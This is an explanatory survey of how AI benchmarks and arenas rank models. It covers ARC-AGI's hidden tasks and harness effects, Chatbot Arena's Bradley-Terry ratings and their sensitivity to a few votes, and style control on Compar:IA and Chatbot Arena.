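Icecuber would have seemed almost as good as Greenblatt's entry from the public scores alone. The gaps reflect more than contamination, though. ARC Prize considers the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 somewhat easier and accepts a difference of up to 10 points as normal. The drops for all three commercial models are within that range. Icecuber's drop of 22 points is larger, and tuning to the public tasks is a likely cause, since its developer could study them while writing the program.

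A more recent pair of scores is harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. ARC Prize describes the public games as harder, so the semi-private score should have been higher. However, there are only 25 public games, each worth about 4 percentage points, so luck on one or two could account for the difference.

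### From near zero to saturation

Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize reported that by December 2025 the best verified commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6 per cent at $2.20 per task. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 89.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 95.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The rise from 3 to 95.8 per cent took 18 months, slightly less time than systems needed to pass the human score on SuperGLUE.

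Leaked answers are unlikely to explain much of this rise. The winning score in the offline competition also went up, from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026, on private tasks that ARC Prize never sends to AI companies.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one.

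### Why one model has two scores

The difference between those two scores comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. (The Open LLM Leaderboard's Harness is a separate product.) OpenAI investigated after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once this record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of it.

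OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

*OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by the news site The Decoder, compared this 38.3 per cent with the 30.2 per cent scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But OpenAI's figure came from the public games, while Anthropic's came from ARC Prize's verified leaderboard, which uses hidden games. Under the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly twice as high on the public games as on the hidden ones, so the comparison does not show which model was better.

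Chollet replied that testers could not use a harness built specially for the benchmark, but could use general settings available to every customer if they reported them clearly. Zeng and colleagues' system illustrates the reason for this rule. Their harness has a model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. By their own account, it scored 99 per cent on the public games in July, when the best verified score on the hidden games was 7.8 per cent. They also reran games with low scores using a second model and kept the better result.

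ARC Prize now publishes results for two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that each developer designed for its own models. The percentages in the table come from Faisal and ARC Prize. ARC Prize's results table lists no harness for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7, but the figure is too high to be the standard score.

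| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points on the standard harness but trails GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapter. The four models' scores span 31 points on the standard harness and less than 3 with the adapter, so ARC-AGI-3 still separates models in the first set-up but is saturated in the second. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even at its lowest reasoning setting.

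Which column to use depends on what one wants to know. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, which also treats all developers alike. OpenAI prefers tests that match the way people use its products. Someone choosing a model for a long task would learn more from the adapter score, provided that the product they buy has the same memory features. Comparing a score from one column with a score from the other is misleading. From GPT-5.6 Sol in July to GPT-6 Astra in September, the score on the standard harness rose by about 55 points, but comparing Sol's 7.8 per cent in one column with Astra's 99.9 per cent in the other gives a rise of 92.

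### What hidden tests cannot settle

Hiding the tasks makes it much harder for a model to score well by having seen the answers, but it also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. Researchers could correct MMLU because they could read it, whereas a wrong answer in a private set may go unnoticed for as long as the set is in use. ARC Prize partly compensates by publishing its testing code, sample tasks and replays of the games.

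Keeping a test hidden does not make its tasks worth testing. Reiter (2025), in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, complains that most leaderboards measure things users don't care about, and that a fixation on benchmarks leads people to undervalue abilities that are hard to measure. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and that a perfect score does not prove AGI. The games also do not test for harmful behaviour, and neither did SuperGLUE's reading tasks.

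Hidden tests also require everyone else to trust whoever holds the answers. ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies whose models it tests, and it announced that five of them gave money towards ARC-AGI-3. Under its policy, donors get no special access, staff with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about it, and the foundation may remove results and ban anyone who cheats. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, yet the 12 runs that ARC Prize published for GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. Outsiders could spot that discrepancy because ARC Prize publishes its costs, but they have no similar way to check whether a company kept the hidden tasks it received. Independent academics review ARC Prize's methods but do not examine every result.

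## Chatbot Arena: how votes become a ranking

Visitors to an arena make up the questions as they go, so its operators don't need to keep them secret. The operators' problem is statistical. They have to turn millions of votes, each comparing two answers to one question, into a single ranking of several hundred models. Chatbot Arena, the largest arena, first used a rating method from chess and later replaced it with a closely related one.

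### From nine models to 427

LMSYS, a research group based mainly at UC Berkeley, opened the site in April 2023. It had recently released its own chatbot, Vicuna, and wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended requests. The launch announcement, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranks nine models using 4,700 votes from about one week. Vicuna came first with 1169 points, and Stability AI's StableLM came last with 858.

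*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 models by January 2024. The project became a company in April 2025, according to the investment researchers at Sacra. That year, LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 3 million votes in total.

On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, according to Arena (2026). The 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, which was the first model to lead the ranking, was 393rd. The company now also runs arenas for images, video, web search and programming. Across all of them, it reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

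### One battle, from prompt to vote

When a visitor enters a request, such as one for a three-day plan for Lisbon with a toddler, the site sends it to two models and shows both answers without the models' names, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). The visitor can ask follow-up questions before voting, although in the early data most people voted after a single exchange. The site reveals the names only after the vote, and the next battle uses a new pair. Votes cast while the names are visible do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Some of the names are aliases for unreleased models.

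Hiding the models' names keeps people from voting for a brand, but a response can still reveal which model wrote it by mentioning the company that made it. Chiang and colleagues therefore removed conversations containing names such as "GPT" and "Anthropic". A moderation tool flagged another 3 per cent of requests as unsafe.

Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10 per cent of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and since 12 May it has counted the votes from these battles in the ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both biases in the same calculation as the ratings and removes their effect. The new battles also brought longer and harder requests and more programming, so the ranking now reflects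 a somewhat different mix of questions.

### Why the site gave up Elo updates

At first LMSYS used the Elo system, which chess organisations have used for over 60 years. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. After the game, each rating changes by K × (actual result − predicted result), where a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and K sets how fast ratings move. With K at 32, a model rated 1400 that beats a model rated 1500 gains about 20 points, because its predicted chance of winning was 36 per cent. The favourite would have gained about 12 points by winning.

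Under this rule, recent games count more than old ones. That suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, better than it suits language models. If two new models start level and each wins one battle against the other, they should end level, but with K at 32 the winner of the second battle finishes 3 points ahead. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) points out that a score of this type never settles on a fixed value, however many votes arrive.

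LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023 explains why the site switched to the Bradley-Terry model. A released model usually stays the same, and LMSYS had all the votes, so it did not need to update the ratings one battle at a time. It had already tried to cancel out the effect of vote order by shuffling the votes 1,000 times and combining the results, which made the ratings stable but the margins of error too wide. The Bradley-Terry model ignores vote order, and it gave almost the same ranking with more accurate margins.

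The new method assumes that a model does not change, so LMSYS stopped pooling the votes for different versions of GPT-4. The March 2023 version had 1201 points and the June version 1152. LMSYS was not sure the older version was really better, since it had left the site in June and had never been compared with the newer models. LMSYS brought it back, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well. A company can also change a model on its own servers without telling anyone, in which case one rating would cover two different models.

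### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor one strength, R, and keeps Elo's formula for the chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger model a 64 per cent chance, and a lead of 400 gives it 91 per cent. Adding the same number to every rating changes no prediction, so the operators must fix the scale by setting one model's rating. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analysed data in which that model was Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points. The scale has shifted over the years. The first version of GPT-4 Turbo had 1217 points in December 2023 and 1313 in November 2026, although the model was the same.

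The operators find the ratings by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles. This result is about 7.5 times more probable if A has a 60 per cent chance of winning each battle than if the two are equally strong. A 60 per cent chance fits the result best, and the formula converts it to a lead of 70 points. For many models, a computer adjusts all the ratings together to maximise the sum of log P(winner beats loser) over all votes.

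With three models, there may be no set of ratings that matches all the results. Suppose A beats B 60 times out of 100, and B beats C equally often. Each result implies a gap of just over 70 points, so A should be 141 points above C and win 69 per cent of their battles. If A beats C only 60 times out of 100, maximum likelihood puts A 47 points above B and B 47 points above C. These ratings predict that A beats B and B beats C 57 per cent of the time, and that A beats C 63 per cent of the time. Each prediction is about 3 percentage points off.

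A vote on the Lisbon plans is one of millions in this calculation. It affects the ratings of the two models in that battle most, but it also slightly affects the ratings of models that have been compared with them, because every rating depends on the others.

#### Ties

The basic formula does not account for ties, which are common. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that 35 per cent of those between unrelated models were ties. The site counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, which is simple but pulls the ratings closer together. In mid-November 2026, the top ten models spanned 29 points on Arena's default leaderboard and 36 points on the version that leaves ties out.

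Some statistical models predict ties directly. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tried two standard ones on Arena data, and both had errors above 10 per cent on ties. Both models use a single number for how readily voters declare a tie. When the researchers let this number vary between pairs of chatbots, the errors became about a hundred times smaller.

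Ratings only compare models with each other, so no treatment of ties can show whether the answers were any good. If every model on the site became equally worse at answering, the ratings could stay the same.

### How certain a rating is

Arena publishes a 95 per cent confidence interval with each rating, such as 1507 ± 5. The interval shows how much the rating might have differed with another sample of similar votes. In 2023 LMSYS calculated it with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of votes at random from the existing ones and refits the ratings to see how much they vary. Chiang and colleagues instead chose a formula called the sandwich estimator. It gave narrower intervals in large samples, where it also remains valid even if voters do not follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. LMArena's public ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, also uses a formula.

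If two models are equally strong, chance can easily shift the share of wins by 1.8 percentage points in either direction after 2,900 votes. Each percentage point equals about 7 rating points, so the rating can shift by about 13 points. This rough estimate is close to the published interval of ±11 for a model with 2,906 votes. Halving the interval takes about four times as many votes.

According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. One model had only 819 votes in mid-November, and its interval was ± 21.

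Arena also publishes a rank spread, the best and worst places a model could hold given all the models' intervals. The best place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's. The worst place is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's. For the model with 819 votes, the spread ran from 225th to 295th.

These intervals only cover random sampling error. If voters tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, collecting more votes will give a more precise measure of their preferences, but they will still tend to overlook it.

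### What a 15-point lead is worth

*AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, shows the text leaderboard for 31 August to 6 September 2026. Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 ± 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was tenth with 1492 ± 5. The 15-point gap gives Claude Fable 5 an expected win rate against Muse Spark 1.1 of 1/(1 + 10^(−15/400)), or 52.2 per cent.

This figure counts ties as half a win. If 35 per cent of battles end in a tie, Claude Fable 5 would win about 53 per cent of the votes that name a winner. A direct comparison of the two models would need around 2,000 votes to distinguish such a small advantage from luck.

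The two intervals do not overlap, so voters probably prefer the first model to the tenth. But the preference is so slight that price or speed would be a better reason to choose between them. Claude Fable 5.1, a newcomer with 2,906 votes, was in third place with a rating of 1504 ± 11. Its true rank could have been anywhere from first to eleventh, or lower.

The gaps were a little wider in November. This table compares the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with four other models. It uses the ratings from Arena's page of 22 November and counts ties as half a win.

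| Gemini 4 Carbon (1527) against | Rating | Lead | Predicted share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, 2nd | 1520 | 7 | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 8th | 1502 | 25 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1436 | 91 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1305 | 222 | 78% |

Arena describes DeepSeek-V4-Flash as solid performance at a hundredth of the price. Counting each tie as half a win, it would still win 37 of 100 battles against the leader. Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, would win 22. Many everyday requests are easy enough for a cheap model, so the best models can look closer together on the leaderboard than they would be on hard work.

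### Which models meet

In the site's first week, LMSYS paired models it expected to be close, then switched to random pairing. Chiang and colleagues later designed a rule that favours pairs where another vote would add the most information. In their simulation, the rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate how often each model beats every other to a set precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. The difference was much smaller for the ratings themselves, which took 16,400 votes with the rule and 17,200 with random pairing.

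If the site shows one pair of models more often than others, that pair could have too much influence on the ratings. The operators correct for this by weighting the votes, so when a pair appears twice as often as another, each of its votes counts half as much.

Under Arena's April 2026 policy, released models usually have equal chances of appearing, but Arena may show new or leading models more often. Every battle must include at least one publicly available model, and up to 80 per cent of battles may also include an unreleased one. Arena says weighting keeps the ratings unbiased however likely each model is to appear, but if two models never meet, there are no votes between them to weight.

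Such models can still get comparable ratings if a chain of battles connects them. Ameli and colleagues state this connection as an assumption of their method. If two groups of models had battled only within their own group, the votes would rank the models in each group but would not show how the groups compare. A retired model from 2023 and one from 2026 may never have faced each other, so their comparison depends on the models that link them, and errors can build up along the chain.

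### What the votes measure well

Chiang and colleagues checked whether visitors ask about a wide enough range of topics. They used software to group the requests by topic and found 600 groups, including poetry, programming, maths and medical questions. The largest group held only about 1 per cent of the requests. About 77 per cent of conversations were in English, and Chinese was the only other language above 2 per cent.

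They also checked whether the requests could reveal differences between models, by having GPT-4 Turbo judge answers to 30 requests from each of several topics. GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B, a free model from Meta, in 97 per cent of comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53 per cent on film recommendations. A rating averages over whatever people happen to ask, but a programmer and a film fan could reasonably rank the same two models differently.

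To check the crowd's votes, Chiang and colleagues took 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley served as experts. They saw the answers without the models' names, looked up the facts with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each battle. The crowd agreed with the experts in 73 to 83 per cent of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 79 to 90 per cent.

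Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality, but much of the agreement in these percentages could be due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than its opponents, and everyone preferred it most of the time. Two people who each chose it in 85 per cent of battles without reading the answers would agree about 75 per cent of the time. The last column below estimates this chance agreement for each pair of raters, based on how often each preferred GPT-4 Turbo. The estimates are approximate because they leave out ties.

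| Opponent of GPT-4 Turbo | Raters | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% |

On average, the crowd agreed with the experts about 5 percentage points more often than chance, and the two experts agreed with each other about 7 points more often than chance. So the experiment shows that the crowd can pick the better model when the difference is large. It is much weaker evidence that the crowd and the experts prefer the same individual answers, and it does not test comparisons between closely matched models, like those at the top of today's leaderboard.

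The crowd also preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B 81 per cent of the time, compared with 87 and 89 per cent for the experts. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference between crowd and experts to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. Random mistakes shrink the gaps between models without changing their order, but the order can change if one model is especially good at sounding right when it is wrong.

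Because its requests are new and open-ended, the arena is well suited to questions such as which of two chatbots people prefer for everyday requests. A few thousand votes measure that preference about as directly as possible.

However, Chiang and colleagues expected the visitors to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, who are not typical users. They also warned that requests in a chat window may not resemble specialist work, and noted that their study looked at how helpful the models were but not how safe.

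### One strength per model

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single number can describe how well a language model does against every opponent. One consequence is transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as it beats B. People's preferences don't have to work like this. A could beat B because it is more accurate, B could beat C because it is friendlier, and C could beat A because its answers are shorter.

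Cycles of this sort seem to matter little on Arena. Bakshi and colleagues compared how often one model beat another with the rate predicted from their results against shared opponents. For unrelated models, the two rates matched almost perfectly. Statistical models that allow for cycles predicted new votes hardly any better than those that don't.

The predictions are worse for models that resemble each other. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B, for example, are a larger and a smaller version of the same Meta model. Based on their results against the same other models, the larger one would be expected to win 60.3 per cent of the decisive votes between them. It won 64.7 per cent of 7,797 such votes.

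Two versions of one model share most of their habits, so the remaining differences may decide a vote between them. This fits an old idea in the theory of choice. Someone who compares two recordings of the same symphony notices the few details that differ and will often pick the slightly better one, while the choice between a symphony and a jazz record is largely a matter of taste.

Bakshi and colleagues measured the effect with a multiplier on the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A multiplier of 1 would mean that the Bradley-Terry model is right. They found these values after leaving out ties:

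| Relation between the two models | Votes from 2023 and 2024 | Votes from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Different sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Same company, different generation | 1.12 | 1.17 |

With a multiplier of 1.37, a predicted 55 per cent becomes 57 and a predicted 70 per cent becomes 76. The 2025 figures are less certain because they come from far fewer votes. The effect is smaller when ties count as half a win, as they do on the leaderboard. The three figures for 2023 and 2024 are then 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

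Similar models also tied more often. About 44 per cent of votes between versions of one model were ties, compared with 35 per cent between unrelated models. So voters tend either to see no difference or to be fairly consistent about which answer is better.

The reason is uncertain. In the 2025 votes, voting was more one-sided when two models' answers were worded more alike, and after accounting for this, whether the models came from the same company hardly mattered. In the older votes, it still did. Different groups of visitors may also want different things from a model, which could produce the same pattern.

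The problem has little effect on the ranking as a whole. About 89 per cent of votes are between unrelated models, and when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the effect, the average model moved by 2.2 points and none moved by more than 8. It matters more to a developer comparing a new version of a model with the old one, because the ratings make the two look more evenly matched than they are. More votes against other opponents would not remove this error, but around 260 direct votes between the two versions would show the true share of wins to within about 3 percentage points.

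### How two votes can change the leader

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change the top model. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ratings. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two moved first place from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview, both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

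In both deleted votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, once to Vicuna 13B, ranked 43rd, and once to a model ranked 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence. If the formula gives a model a 95 per cent chance of winning, a win differs from the prediction by only 0.05, while a loss differs by 0.95 and has 19 times as much influence on the rating. Huang and colleagues showed the two battles to a newer AI model, which predicted that a typical user would probably have voted the other way.

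They ran the same test on other collections of votes:

| Collection | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena (building websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers from the web) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
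| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues think MT-bench's ranking was more stable because it used experts and a set of 80 carefully written questions. But MT-bench compared only six models, and whether removing a few votes changes the top model depends heavily on how close the top two are. Basketball rankings have the same weakness, though they use game results rather than votes. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

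The two deleted votes were also the worst possible choice. Deleting two votes at random would almost never change the leader unless the top models were practically tied. These two were, as both versions of GPT-4 Turbo had a rating of 1313 in mid-November 2026, after roughly 100,000 votes each.

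## Compar:IA: what makes people vote for an answer

Compar:IA is an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. As on Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two unnamed models and vote, but most write in French. The government publishes the conversations along with the votes, so researchers can check what winning answers have in common. They tend to be longer, with more bold text and more varied vocabulary, but it is hard to tell whether voters respond to the presentation or to better content that happens to come with it.

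### A public arena in French

The Ministry of Culture runs Compar:IA with DINUM, the government's directorate for digital affairs. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) explain in *compar:IA* that the project began as a way to give developers French training data without infringing copyright. French made up only 0.16 per cent of the training text of Meta's Llama 2, for example, and large open collections of human preferences are rare in languages other than English.

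Visitors don't need an account. They tick a box to let others reuse the data. They can react to single messages or vote on the whole conversation, and the site then shows the models' names and an estimate of the electricity used. By 7 February 2026, more than 300,000 people had visited the site and cast over 250,000 votes. About 89 per cent of the requests were in French.

The site has four modes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) found that 72 per cent of the votes studied came from the random mode, in which the site picks both models, and 19 per cent from the custom mode, in which the visitor picks them. The other two modes pair a large model with a small one, or two small models with each other.

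Before releasing any data, the team uses a language model to look for personal information and leaves out every conversation in which the model finds any, about 5 per cent of the total. Anyone may analyse the rest, but they may not use answers from proprietary models for training. The French Ministry of Culture now publishes a single dataset with more than 675,000 pairs of answers and about 208,000 recorded preferences.

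Nobody knows exactly who the voters are, because the site does not ask for their age or profession. Schools and universities use it widely, and Termignon and colleagues expected a national digital-skills programme to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026. They suspect that users keep confidential work questions to themselves, since the government may publish whatever users type. Compar:IA has had a leaderboard since November 2025, but the team calls it exploratory and educational. They warn that comparing two answers can miss factual gaps and safety problems.

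### How style control works

Style control means adding answer length and formatting to the ranking model, to separate their association with votes from the model's own rating. Zilinskas and colleagues, whose first author works at Compar:IA, applied it to 137,293 French-language votes that named a winner. Some conversations had continued after the vote, so they measured only the text that the voter had seen. Their formula extends the Bradley-Terry model:

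P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δ_f)

- β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models.
- Δ_f is the difference between the two answers on a feature f, such as the amount of bold text. The unit is one standard deviation, a typical size for this difference across all battles.
- γ_f is the strength of the association between that feature and winning. It has the same value for every model.
- Σ adds up the products γ_f Δ_f for all the features.
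- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1.

A computer finds the β and γ values that together best fit the votes. Without the γ terms, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model on a different scale.

For bold text, γ is about 0.10 when the formula includes every feature the researchers measured, so an answer with one standard deviation more bold text has 11 per cent higher odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing). If two equally strong models gave answers that were otherwise alike, the answer with that much more bold text would win 52.6 per cent of the time.

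That equals about 18 points on the usual rating scale, slightly more than the gap between first and tenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in early September 2026. A model that consistently used more bold text than its rivals could gain several places if Arena's voters reacted the same way.

### What the winning answers had in common

The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning change when each feature increases by one standard deviation. The first column gives results with each formatting feature tested alone, the second with all five tested together, and the third with length and several measures of language added. The third column covers the 127,092 votes with all measurements available.

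| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

The formatting figures shrink because the features tend to appear together. A long answer usually has more headers, lists and bold text than a short one, so the figure for a feature tested alone also reflects the others. The association with lists almost disappears in the third column.

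To measure vocabulary, Zilinskas and colleagues calculated the share of different words in every stretch of 50 words in an answer. They used short stretches because common words such as "the" recur, which lowers the share in a longer text even if the writing is just as varied. An answer can score high by using the precise terms for its subject, even if the writing is not elegant. However, leaving out capitalised words, a rough way to remove names, only reduced the figure from 16.8 to 13.3 per cent.

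Bold text was associated with 15.8 per cent higher odds of winning when the voter had sent one message, but only 3.1 per cent higher odds after two or more. The figure for vocabulary hardly changed with conversation length. Perhaps people rely less on layout once they have seen how a model handles a follow-up question. But visitors decide whether to continue, so those who do may differ in other ways from those who stop.

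### Why the adjusted ranking is not simply the truer one

Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

Compar:IA's live leaderboard uses style control by default. On 27 July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508, from the French company Mistral, from second to 28th. The prior expectation that GPT-5.3 is better is not independent evidence for the adjusted order, although it would make that order more believable to many people. The adjustment also moved Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15th to 27th, while the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed fourth.

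Style control can lower the rating of a model that often wins by being thorough, because length and formatting can be part of a good answer. Suppose someone asks which documents they need to renew a passport. One model lists all five, and the other gives a shorter answer that leaves out two. The voter picks the first because it is complete, but the formula attributes part of that win to length.

The votes give some support to this explanation. In battles with shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6 per cent higher odds of winning, compared with only 6.3 per cent in battles with longer answers. If voters simply liked long answers, the two figures would probably be closer, whereas extra length is most useful when an answer is too short to cover the question.

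Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that do not use arena votes. The ranking adjusted for formatting matched all seven slightly less closely than the raw ranking did. If style control removed only bias, it should have matched them more closely. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after adjusting for everything (1 would mean the same order).

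These differences are too small, and the benchmarks cover too few of the models, to show that the raw ranking is better. The comparison with the Epoch index left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508, so it cannot settle the two most striking cases. Still, the results are reason enough not to treat the adjusted ranking as a measure of ability with the bias removed.

An arena could separate the two explanations with an experiment that shows some voters an answer with bold text and headers and others the same words without them. Until someone does this, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side. A buyer who sees a model ranked second in one and 28th in the other at least learns that its position depends heavily on presentation.

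### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The method dates from August 2024, when many users wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet in some comparisons. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced controls for length, headers, bold text and lists. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

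LMSYS measured each feature as a relative difference, (A − B)/(A + B). Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. The Compar:IA study used the plain difference, which is 20 tokens in both cases, so the two studies' coefficients are not comparable.

On Chatbot Arena, length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and 0.019 for bold text. The features overlapped there too, so the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 without length in the formula. LMSYS acknowledged that longer answers may also be better, for instance when explaining its reasoning step by step helps a model reach the right answer.

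Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added controls for emoji and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, and controlling for tone lowered the rank of Grok-3 and raised that of Claude 3.7. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, probably because some visitors ask the model to make fun of them. In those battles the visitor asked for a harsh tone, so it would be odd to call the preference a bias.

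### Whether voters notice errors

None of these features measures whether an answer is right. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used a language model to score the accuracy of both answers from 0 to 10 in 128,317 Arena battles from 2024 and 2025. They estimated how much each choice depended on accuracy, style and which model wrote the answer.

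Accuracy had the largest effect, mostly at the low end of the scale. All else equal, a typical user would have a 73 per cent chance of choosing an answer scored 7 over one scored 3, but only a 57 per cent chance of choosing an answer scored 10 over one scored 7. An answer one standard deviation longer would win 60 per cent of the time. Voters usually reject an answer that is badly wrong, but extra length can outweigh a smaller mistake.

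Users' tastes also differ widely. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16 per cent of users give accuracy no weight, although errors in the AI's scoring may account for some of this. A table slightly helps an answer on average, but 42 per cent of users would prefer the answer without one, so a single adjustment for style cannot suit everyone.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji studied the same question by having raters, including crowdworkers, experts and language models, judge deliberately flawed answers. The raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

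### DSArena: good charts or correct work

Errors are even harder to spot when the answer is a 13-page statistical report. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena for data analysis. Users upload their own data and ask a question about it, such as what drives house prices in a city. They choose one model and the site adds another. Each model writes and runs code, then delivers a report. Users vote without knowing which model wrote which report. Over four months, 779 people cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

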